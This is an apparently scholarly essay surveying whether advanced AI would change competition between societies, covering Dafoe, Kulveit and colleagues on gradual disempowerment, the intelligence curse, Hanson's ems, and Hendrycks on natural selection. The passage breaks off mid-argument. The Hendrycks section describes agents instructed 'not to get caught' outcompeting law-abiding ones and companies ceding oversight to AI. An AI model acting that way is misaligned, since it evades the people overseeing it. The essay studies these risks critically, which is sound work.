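# Does advanced AI change the nature of competition between societies, as farming and industry did?

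## What the question is and where it comes from

Societies compete for land, trade, people and influence. States use armies and tariffs, firms take each other's customers, and ways of life compete more slowly, as their followers raise more children or win more converts. Twice in the last ten thousand years or so, first with farming and then with industry, this competition helped spread a new way of producing things across most of the inhabited world. Many of the societies that held out lost land or independence.

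Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI would bring a transition as deep as those to farming and industry, and whether competition between societies would still work as it did before. Some think it would not, chiefly because a state or a firm could then win without needing many people. Others reply that economists and political scientists already have adequate theories of markets, arms races and the spread of technology, and that AI is only a new case to which those theories apply.

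### How a practice spreads that nobody wanted

Suppose one person in a hundred in a region farms and the rest forage. The farmers eat worse than the foragers but raise more children, so their population grows a tenth of a percentage point faster each year. After five thousand years, farmers make up about 60 per cent of the population, even if no forager envied them and nobody fought. The figures are invented, but they illustrate *selection*, in which organisations, practices or agents that grow or spread faster come to make up more of the whole. The same thing can happen among cafés. If the profitable ones open branches and the others close, the typical cup of coffee can taste different after twenty years even though no café changed its recipe.

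Selection of this kind is slow, and people can see it coming. A society may copy a stronger neighbour before that neighbour displaces it, so a practice can spread through fear as well as through numbers. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give examples of both. Farming societies, which could grow larger on their extra food, gradually killed off the hunter-gatherers who did not adapt. After Britain industrialised, states that failed to do the same fell behind in production and national strength, so others had reason to industrialise even where this meant disregarding values they held. Japan, by their account, largely did without firearms for over two hundred years under a social order that the samurai dominated, until the threat of Western colonisation in 1853 forced it to take them up again, along with Western institutions that its elite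 had not wanted. They conclude from such cases that competitive pressure has largely determined the course of human history so far, more than anyone's deliberate attempt to realise their values.

Three short examples can illustrate this strong reading of history but hardly establish it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, has done more than most to turn it into a theory. In 2015 he gave the name "military–economic adaptationism" to the idea that economic and military competition narrow the paths along which a society and its technology can develop. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, his hosts describe this as technology opening doors and competition pushing societies through them. Dafoe himself says that history is not the sum of what people try to do, because a system of rivals can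 push back against an effort as hard as anyone pushes. His example of an unwelcome result is farming, which spread even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after its adoption and stayed low until the industrial revolution.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this sort of claim as "technological determinism". They argue that people with rival designs and interests shaped the bicycle, and that any of them might have prevailed. Dafoe accepts much of this but thinks both sides can be right at different scales. Over a few years, people's choices decide a great deal. Across many societies and several centuries, societies whose choices leave them weak tend to disappear, and those choices disappear with them. He also grants that people can steer how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first, even where the broad direction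 is hard to resist.

The argument is older than AI. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, uses a similar one to repair Marx's theory of history. He argues that societies live among rivals, and that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a given culture or state will survive. A society can still refuse a technology for a long time if no strong rival is near, as Japan's two centuries of refusal suggest. The theory implies only that such refusals are fragile.

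The rivals do not simply agree to stop, partly because of what economists call an *externality*, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. At a concert, one person stands up to see better and blocks the view of those behind, who then stand up too. Soon everyone is standing and sees no better than before, but anyone who sat down alone would see even less. Similarly, whatever one competitor does to improve its chance of winning lowers the chances of the rest. Since that harm falls on others, each competitor does too much of it, even though each is behaving sensibly given what the others are doing.

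### What "transformative" means

Farming and industry became the usual comparison for AI largely through Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for a grant-making foundation that planned to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky wanted a term for AI of the greatest historical importance, whether or not it had all the abilities of a human mind. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

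Because the rough definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems might be able to do, unaided, all the work human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. Second, they might be able to perform, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016. Third, a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main driver of a transition. He notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

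Only the route through jobs and wages refers to AI doing people's work across the economy. A breakthrough in surveillance could count as transformative while nearly everyone kept their job. So a person can firmly believe in transformative AI and still doubt that it would make people unnecessary to a society's success. Much of the dispute in the literature is about whether it would.

Other writers soon used the word more loosely. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone observed in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* that some people meant a change like the one electricity brought, and others a change like farming or industry. The fuller version of their paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses historical examples to distinguish three levels of transformation. The first is an extreme effect on one narrow but important part of life, such as the effect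 of nuclear weapons on war and diplomacy. The second comes from general purpose technologies such as electricity, the steam engine and the computer, which people use across the economy, which keep improving, and which make further inventions possible. The highest level is that of farming and industry, "production revolutions" that altered the nature of civilisation.

They also offer a measurement for the industrial revolution. They plot average world output and average war-making capacity from about 2000 BCE to the end of the twentieth century, and both lines bend sharply upwards in the industrial period, even on a logarithmic scale, which flattens ordinary growth. No other technological change has moved both so far. In their account, change at every level is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Removing electricity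 now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons persist because everyone knows how to make use of them and great powers plan accordingly.

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is beginning to look like a general purpose technology. Based on the record of such technologies, he expects broad economic, military and political change that arrives gradually and unevenly, because there are many frictions in putting a new technology to use. He also argues that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, it would probably set off a period of unusually profound change. The closest parallels in world history would then be the Neolithic revolution (the adoption of farming) and the industrial revolution.

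The argument depends heavily on that "if", which two terms from economics help explain. A *complement* makes human work more valuable, as a good oven does for a baker. A *substitute* replaces human work, as ticket barriers replaced the people who punched tickets. Most large technologies have been both, for different people, but over the long run the complementary effect has been stronger. An essay from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) points out that two centuries of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. By making workers more productive, technology can raise demand for them and increase their pay. Under Garfinkel's condition, this would no longer be true for most work.

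Garfinkel's analogy is also awkward because farming and industry both needed large numbers of workers. If AI replaced human labour in most domains, farming and industry would be the nearest precedents for the depth of the change, but the change would come from removing that need for workers. They could be the closest analogues, as Garfinkel claims, without being very close.

### Size, kind and a test for novelty

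Definitions like Karnofsky's measure how big a change is. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he was writing for, later published a short note stressing that by "transformative" it meant something of extremely large magnitude, well beyond what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a fourth industrial revolution. But an enormous change can leave the nature of competition as it was. If AI tripled every country's output in the same year, everyone would be richer, but countries would rank as before and would need the same things to move up. Conversely, nuclear weapons added little to any country's economic output, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not count them as a general purpose technology, yet they changed what a great power could hope to gain by attacking another.

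Much writing on AI does not separate how large a change AI brings from what kind of change it is. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for instance, mainly asks whether AI fits the established pattern of technological revolutions, with steady progress and gradual diffusion, or amounts to a "singularity", a break after which familiar laws, trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete. That choice is too coarse for a question about competition, because AI might change one part of competition and leave the others unchanged. It is better to ask separately whether AI changes how intense competition is, what competition rewards, and who competes.

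*Intensity* is the amount of competitive pressure. Dafoe defines this pressure as the rate at which an actor's chance of winning rises with its own effort or sacrifice, while its rivals' efforts stay the same. On a graph of the chance of winning against effort, it is the slope. In a lottery where everyone gets one free ticket, the slope is flat because effort makes no difference. It is nearly flat for a competitor who is very far ahead or behind. It is steep when rivals are level and a little more effort could decide the outcome, which is when an actor has most reason to give up other things it values. AI would make competition new in this respect if it steepened the slope for many actors at once. It might also flatten the slope, for example by putting one actor so far ahead that the others could not catch up.

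*What competition rewards* means which traits help a competitor win. This is different from how intense the competition is, as a chess tournament shows. If the organizers invite only players of nearly equal strength, the competition becomes more intense, because one more hour of preparation may now settle a game. If they cut the time for each game from two hours to three minutes, the players try just as hard, but quick recall starts to beat deep calculation. For societies, the relevant traits have included population size, health, schooling, capital, weapons and the ability to get strangers to work together. The question is whether AI would make some of these traits irrelevant or change their order of importance.

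*The competitors* might change. If chess programs entered a tournament, a theory of how players train, tire and lose their nerve would not apply to them. Until now the competitors have been people, or groups of people such as tribes, firms and states, which has limited how fast they could grow, copy a success or change their aims. An AI system that could be copied in an afternoon, or a company run entirely by AI systems, might not have those limits.

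Competition can intensify without any change in what wins it. When the American commodore Matthew Perry brought steam-powered warships into Tokyo Bay in 1853, the pressure on Japan rose almost overnight because he had drawn it into a contest in which steam and guns were already decisive. A rise in intensity alone is a difference of degree, though it may be ruinous for those who live through it, and existing theories of rivalry can account for it because they treat pressure as a variable. A change in what wins, or in who is competing, more plausibly counts as a change in the nature of competition. Later sections apply this three-part test of intensity, what wins and who competes to farming and industry, and then to AI.

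### How competition became an argument about AI

The worry that competition might select against what people value entered this literature before anyone spoke of transformative AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that unchecked evolution among future beings would favour forms of life containing little that people care about. For some years afterwards, this worry received less attention than another argument, which Bostrom did most to develop in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). That argument concerns *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its developers or users intend. It doesn't depend on rivalry between societies, because a single misaligned system would be dangerous if it became powerful enough, suddenly enough.

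Dafoe brought competition back into the discussion with his 2018 research agenda for the governance of AI. He described transformative AI as AI that could bring radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", and he included what he calls value erosion, the loss of things people care about because an actor that keeps them loses its competitive position. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object, with some justification, that he doesn't define "radical". Still, states and firms compete for wealth and power, so his description suits questions about rivalry better than Karnofsky's does.

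A year later, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) found that people who gave priority to AI no longer agreed on why. The case in *Superintelligence* had combined misalignment with a sudden jump in what AI could do, and had concluded that catastrophe was likely. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped the sudden jump and kept the misalignment. Others had moved to dangers that did not depend on misalignment: people might misuse AI, it might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might erode human values. These newer arguments were generally much less detailed than the old one, and Adamczewski wanted to know which of them actually motivated people. If competition erodes values whenever a powerful technology comes along, it is not clear why AI deserves special mention.

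Later surveys of the subject regularly include this argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, for example, includes the claim that competition can create selection pressures that lead to outcomes no party wants. Clarke and Whittlestone say that competition has mostly steered history, and they think it plausible that advanced AI will change this. In their view, AI might help people cooperate and so give them more deliberate control over the future than they have ever had, or it might take away whatever chance of control they have now.

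Attempts to fill the gap have produced four main positions. The first is that AI would change what competition rewards. On this view, states and firms have had to look after people partly because they needed their labour, taxes and willingness to fight, and AI would remove that need. The second is that the competitors themselves would change, as AI systems and the organisations they run began to grow, copy themselves and undergo selection in their own right. The third, held by sceptics, is that existing theories already cover the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is close to this view, and expects that if AI is a normal technology, its harms will resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality. The fourth is that AI would concentrate power so far that competition would weaken or stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025)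 take this possibility seriously in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where the grand challenges they expect from rapid progress in AI include both the concentration of power and the lock-in of values, meaning that values become fixed for a very long time.

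## The view that AI removes competition's need for people

Most worries about an AI race concern safety. A laboratory or an army that fears losing may skip tests it would otherwise have run. Dafoe (2020), in the essay *AI Governance*, observed that competitors may sacrifice anything else people value for the same reason. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He thought this value erosion could, in the long run, fill the world with countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

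Nobody has to intend any of this. Dafoe gives the example of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one person or group for these harms.

### Dafoe's argument and the objection from history

Put that way, the argument gives no reason to single out AI. Dafoe supplied one two years later in a handbook chapter, also titled *AI Governance*. His reasoning there comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

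1. When the stakes of a contest are high, competitors trade away things of value that do not help them win.
2. Since industrialisation, educated, free and supportive people have helped states and firms to win.
3. AI could end this, if it replaces human labour more than it complements it and if it reduces rulers' need for their citizens' support.
4. Competition would then stop favouring human welfare, and might wear it down.

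The premise about trade-offs has limits. Competition doesn't erode a value that helps someone win. If car buyers pay extra for safety, manufacturers compete to provide it. Competitors also don't necessarily give up everything they can. In a standard model, two rational and well-informed rivals bid for a prize and pay their bids whether they win or lose. Dafoe reports that each typically gives up about a third of what the prize is worth to it. He expects real races between great powers to go worse, because leaders may misjudge the risks or feel that their honour is at stake. The number of competitors also matters. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work. A central finding of the model, by University of Chicago dean Bueno de Mesquita,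 is that a high degree of competition can make the race riskier.

It can also be hard to tell real pressure from a pretext. Dafoe gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies, which may have been true but was also convenient for Facebook.

Dafoe considers the common objection that societies have competed with ever better technology for thousands of years, yet people have become healthier, richer and freer in the long run. Those who raise it usually add that people brought about these improvements on purpose, and point to figures such as the founders of the United States.

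He replies that the record is less favourable than the objection assumes, as the aftermath of farming shows. He adds that the improvement after the industrial revolution may have come from how useful people were at the time. Machines made workers more productive, and educated, free workers were especially productive once economies came to depend on knowledge. A country's power and wealth increasingly depended on educated, free citizens who supported their government. If so, the good record comes from about two hundred years in which the second premise was true, and is no guide to a period in which that premise is false.

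This is a good reply to anyone who just assumes the trend will continue. But it works only if people's usefulness caused the improvement, and Dafoe says only that the gains "may be attributable" to it. A critic could accept every date in his account and still think that reformers, voters and trade unions caused most of the improvement.

### What ties the economy, culture and the state to people

Dafoe covers the mechanism in a paragraph, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) works it out at length. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think economies, cultures and states are roughly aligned today partly because people control them deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. A system that fails to meet its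 people's basic needs therefore eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A follow-up post by one of the team, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, says more bluntly that most of the alignment comes from humans being "extremely useful".

If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of tie weaken. The result could be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without anyone seizing power. David Duvenaud, another member of the team, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future in this way even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals.

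Wages link economic competition to people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of that output has gone to labour. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas. None of them needs to care about her, because they serve her for money, which she has mainly because she does useful work too.

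If AI does that work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers. Unless governments redistribute money on a scale they have never attempted, households will then have less to spend, and firms will have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a break with earlier automation, which took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic but a person still had to work out which sums to do, while AI systems increasingly do both.

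Firms would have several reasons to make the switch even if their managers regretted it. A rival that lets AI decide on investments and suppliers may act faster. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but little of the kind for machines. The switch can also come sooner if students and firms expect AI to take over a trade, because they stop investing in the skills for it and soon there are fewer skilled people to hire.

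Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In the mild outcome, people grow richer, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities in a nominally very wealthy economy. The team doubts that owning shares would protect people, citing Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports the mild outcome better than the severe one, since the aristocrats lost influence but did not go hungry.

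Until now, culture has also needed people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that spread by copying. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and crafts do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. The need for human carriers has limited the damage, because an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its neighbours. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on cultural material themselves. If they came to do most of this, an idea could flourish while the people exposed to it did badly. Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his critique of the paper.

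Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The team admits that the harm has been small. The example is also weaker than they need, since it was people who spread Sydney, because they found it interesting.

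The state relies on its citizens for taxes, work and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this reliance did much to make states more responsive to their citizens. AI could weaken it in several ways at once. If AI systems produce most of the income, they also generate most of the tax revenue. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a government suppress a protest without needing thousands of officers. Dafoe similarly notes that commanders would no longer have to rely on officers who might object to shooting civilians. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may need help from other AI systems to understand it.

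Governments would have reasons to accept this. They fear falling behind other states, AI administrators may be cheaper, and a well-controlled AI official does not take bribes or build a following. In the mild version, elections continue and public services may improve, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and voters find it harder to follow or challenge the decisions.

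### How a loss in one place speeds losses elsewhere

People might hope to use one of these systems to fix another, for example by voting for laws that protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can also shape politics and culture. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway legislators and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and each success would leave them with more money for the next campaign.

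Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households can buy things again, but their livelihood now depends on a state that needs them less than it used to. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens similarly gains power over what they read and believe. And if voters get more direct control over the state, whatever has distorted the culture can more easily distort policy.

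Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* (2026) extends this to people's abilities. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises it, human inefficiency leads institutions to delegate more to AI, people's abilities waste away from lack of use, and resistance becomes steadily harder. On this account, delegation to AI would be part of the reason people became less useful.

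*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also criticises the original paper, arguing that its framework assumes institutions already serve people well enough for their corrections to work. If they do not, everything built on that assumption needs to be reconsidered. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that today's systems satisfy people only in part, and their central claim survives the criticism because even a weak tie between institutions and people can become weaker. The criticism does more damage to their remedies, since mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures all need institutions willing and able to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

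### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what powerful people would gain from looking after everyone else. They compare a future with AGI to states rich in oil or minerals, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive on a larger scale, where AI replaces oil and companies are affected as well as states. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison. How well it fits depends on the historical record of oil states.

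Their account is most detailed about firms. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than a company's junior employees, and costs $10,000 a year to do one person's work. The chief executive may like the juniors and dread dismissing them, but she tries the system, finds that it works better without human help, and knows that her competitors have it too.

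Drago and Laine expect most firms to go through "pyramid replacement", in which AI replaces staff from the bottom of the organisation chart upward. Firms begin by hiring fewer beginners, which saves money and avoids layoffs. As AI systems improve, they take over the work of the remaining junior staff, and managers lay those people off during a recession or after a bad quarter. Middle managers go next, then senior ones, until only the top executives are left, directing AI systems. In some firms the board might replace the executives too, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step.

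They describe this as a default that policy or technology could change, and list things that would slow it, including regulation, unions and sceptical managers. They expect physical work and jobs that rest on prestige or personal relationships to last longer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago also discusses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use at work but never write down, as a barrier to automation.

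Pyramid replacement would also remove one of the main ways outsiders rise. Large firms recruit talented beginners because they need people to promote. If even exceptional talent no longer gave a firm an advantage, those who already owned capital or controlled AI would have little reason to let anyone else in. Drago and Laine fear that the existing hierarchy would then become fixed.

The intelligence curse differs somewhat from the future Kulveit and colleagues fear most. In both accounts, competition rewards capital and computing power instead of ordinary people. Under the intelligence curse, a small group may stop needing everyone else but remain in charge and decide how to use the gains. In the severe forms of gradual disempowerment, even owners and ministers lose control to AI systems.

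### A state that stops living on wages

AI could change a government's reasons for looking after people by changing where its tax revenue comes from. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on profits. A generation later, AI does most of the work, and the government still raises 100, but 20 comes from taxes on wages and 80 from taxes on the profits of four AI companies.

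Suppose that, before AI replaces much human work, better schooling for one year's pupils costs the government 10 and raises their lifetime earnings by 40. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the treasury gets 12 back, so the government has a financial reason to fund schooling even if it doesn't care about children. Once there is less work that schooling prepares people for, the same spending raises earnings by only 10, and the treasury gets 3 back. The government can still pay for schools, but it loses money by doing so. If it spends the 10 on power stations for data centres instead and taxable profits rise by 40, it gets 12 back.

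The change also gives the government less reason to listen to workers. Before it, a month-long strike by half the workforce costs the treasury a little over 3. Afterward, the same strike costs less than 1. Each AI company pays the treasury about 20, so a company that threatens to move abroad puts far more revenue at risk than the strikers do, and the government will probably listen to it first.

An epidemic that keeps a tenth of the workforce at home for a year used to cost the treasury 8 and now costs it 2, so the government has less financial reason to protect people. But if the army and the police still consist of people, the government has another reason to protect them, because it needs healthy, loyal recruits. Only automated security forces would remove this second reason, which is why Kulveit and colleagues treat taxes, security and law together.

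Votes are also unaffected at first. If elections are fair, a government that lets the schools decay can still lose office, whoever pays the taxes. The change removes the reasons that even a callous or unelected government would have had to look after its people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments may later roll back citizens' rights, because a government risks less by doing so when it depends less on its citizens.

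Without a rival, the government in this example *may* neglect its people, but nothing forces it to, and it could spend its AI revenue generously for ever. If a hostile neighbour puts its school budget into data centres and uses the returns to buy weapons, the generous government falls a little further behind each year, until it has to choose between its schools and its security. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem with their own remedies. If only some countries limit AI to protect human influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

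The size of this penalty would depend on how much of a country's wealth goes to its people's welfare. Suppose the things people need for a good life take half of national output today. If AI multiplied output by ten, they would take a twentieth, and a rival that spent nothing on its people would gain only a small advantage, which might not matter unless the two countries were nearly level. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this argument by noting that land, energy and raw materials do not multiply with output in the same way, so competition for them could make even a modest standard of living expensive. They do not estimate how expensive, though the size of the penalty depends heavily on it.

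### When scruples become a handicap

MacAskill and Moorhouse add to Dafoe's argument about usefulness by describing pressures that could operate even if people stayed useful. They expect AI to bring a period of explosive growth, in which a country could pull ahead of more careful ones by taking shortcuts on safety, ignoring environmental protections, or being the quickest to grab newly valuable resources. Even if no disaster followed, power would shift towards the least conscientious. The more careful countries and companies might also lower their standards to keep up.

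Their most striking case is blackmail. Suppose AI makes it easier to engineer a biological weapon that might also kill the people who release it. A group that does not care whether its own members live could credibly threaten to use it, which a government that values its citizens' lives could not do. Concern for people is then a disadvantage, which goes further than Dafoe's claim that it would stop being an advantage.

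MacAskill and Moorhouse offer these as possibilities and do not say how likely they are. They grant that competition without coercion has been a major force for progress, leading firms to lower prices and scientists to discard false ideas. They also describe how AI could help rivals reach agreements, which often fail because each side would have to reveal secrets that weaken its position. AI negotiators could exchange the secrets, settle on terms, report only the agreement and forget the rest. If that worked, it might prevent some of the races that reward recklessness.

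### Which premises carry the weight

Few people would deny that competitors sometimes sacrifice what does not help them win. The argument rests mainly on the claims that people are treated well in large part because they are useful, and that AI will end this usefulness. Forecasts and labour-market evidence address whether AI will replace people or still need them, but forecasts about jobs bear mostly on one of the two halves of Dafoe's condition. A state could replace nearly all its workers and still need its citizens as soldiers, as voters or as people who obey the law without constant force.

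The claim about usefulness is harder to test. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who earn little and do not fight, which suggests that votes and affection can protect people who are no longer useful. A defender of the argument can reply that retired people vote in states that still need most other adults, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to receive them later. No country has yet been able to do without most of its people, so the example of pensioners does not settle whether votes alone would protect them. The argument holds only if votes alone would not be enough, which Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear but cannot show.

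This argument concerns what competition rewards, one of the three things about competition that AI might change. States and firms with human leaders could go on competing exactly as before, and the ones that spent least on people would do better. The argument does not require new competitors or more intense competition, though steady rivalry would produce the same effect more slowly. If the premises hold, AI would change the nature of competition and not only its degree.

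How new the change would be depends on which need for people AI removes. Dafoe discusses the need for educated, free and supportive people, which he says is about two centuries old, while Kulveit and colleagues discuss the need for people at all, which is as old as society. If AI ended only the first need, competition might come to resemble that of the farming age, when rulers could ignore their subjects' schooling and opinions but still had to keep enough of them alive to bring in the harvest. If AI ended the second need too, rulers would not need their subjects at all, which did not happen in either of the earlier transitions.

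## The view that AI creates a new kind of competitor

A government that lives on taxes from data centres may neglect its people, but its ministers still grow old and disagree with one another. If it finds a better way to run its army, its neighbours may need twenty years to learn it. Some researchers expect AI to remove these limits too, because the competitors, or the parts of them that make decisions, would be software. That would change who competes, even if competition still rewarded the same things.

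### What software can do that firms and states cannot

A successful firm is hard to copy. When it opens a branch with new staff, the branch often works less well, because the firm's success depended partly on the habits of people who stayed behind. An AI system, by contrast, is a set of files, so every copy starts with everything the original had learned. Faithful copying matters for selection because an advantage can build up over generations only if each generation keeps it.

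Owners can also edit the copies. A developer can add a skill to one AI system and pass it to all later ones, whereas a blacksmith's daughter has to learn the trade from the beginning. According to a press release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, AI that evolves could likewise inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs could evolve quickly because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. This is plausible for small edits to an existing system. Training a large new model takes far longer, so the pace would depend on how much small edits can achieve.

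The last difference concerns welfare. People who work eighteen hours a day soon become sick and careless, so even a ruthless employer limits their hours. Software needs electricity and cooling, but not rest. If an AI system can be miserable at all, it may work just as well when miserable as when content.

### The floor under competition

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways competition among such beings could go wrong. In one, people hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software modules, because a module that negotiates better than its owner gives the owner an advantage. The process ends with enterprises made up entirely of modules, none of them conscious, whose economy could keep growing more complex without benefiting anyone.

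In Bostrom's other scenario, minds run on computers and copy themselves, and those that work all the time leave more copies than those that also joke, dance and fall in love. He suggests that people may have evolved a taste for some of these things as a way to show off, since only someone with health and wits to spare can put effort into them. If minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by opening themselves to inspection, the display would waste time and selection would remove it.

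The economist Robin Hanson described such a world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains that can do whatever those people could do. Suppose, for illustration, that an em costs $5,000 a year to run and earns $50,000. Its owner can make another copy and keep the difference, and so can everyone else, until so many ems are looking for work that the wage falls close to $5,000. Human wages do not fall this quickly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. Hanson expects most ems to be copied from a small number of unusually productive people, and to live mainly for work at wages near the cost of their hardware. He does not regard this as a catastrophe, and thinks most ems would find their lives worth living.

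Clarke and Whittlestone infer from these two works that competition could turn out worse for digital people than for biological people, even if the competitive pressure is the same as people and nations face now. Biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to survive and keep competing, which limits how bad a future shaped by competition can get. Digital people might have no such minimum, and might come under pressure to edit their own preferences to become more productive.

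The floor argument differs from the usual account of value erosion. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, for instance, defines value erosion as an increase in how much competition shapes the future. If the floor argument is right, a government could show that AI had not intensified competition at all and still have reason to worry.

The floor under biological people was never very high, and it protected populations better than individuals. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners worked enslaved people to death and bought others, which they could do as long as traders kept bringing more. Cheap replacement had already removed the floor for these people, and software would make replacement nearly free everywhere. How bad that is depends on whether digital workers have experiences. If they do, the future could contain a great deal of suffering, and if they don't, it would resemble Bostrom's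 economy of modules, in which there is nobody to suffer. Nobody has yet made a digital person, and the argument does not show that anyone will.

### Hendrycks on natural selection

Hendrycks's argument does not need emulated brains. It applies to AI agents of the kind companies already build, meaning systems that pursue a task over many steps with some independence. He begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things:

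1. *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
2. *Retention*: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects variation because armies, firms and private users will adapt AI to their different purposes. Retention can happen without literal reproduction, since a company that trains a new model from scratch still reuses the designs, data and training methods that worked last time. Differential fitness arises because customers adopt some systems and drop others, and rivals imitate whatever sells. He gives the example of Internet Explorer, which lost its users to Chrome and which Microsoft replaced with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

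So far this is hard to dispute. Hendrycks then makes two stronger claims, that selection may become the dominant force in AI development and that selection tends to produce selfishness. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner. This helps the lions spread their own genes, though they don't intend it.

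Hendrycks applies this to AI through the constraints that companies place on their agents. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, and occasionally something profitable that the first cannot. Over many contracts the second firm will do a little better, and other firms will copy it. Meanwhile, people stop checking what their agents do. A company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year may stop giving it detailed briefs, then let it plan whole campaigns, and eventually give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to hand over this control fall behind. He concludes that building some safe AI systems would not be enough, because less scrupulous ones would displace them.

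The step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness is the weak one. The conditions guarantee that some traits will spread but do not determine which. Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, a general mathematical description of selection, and writing it out makes the gap visible:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

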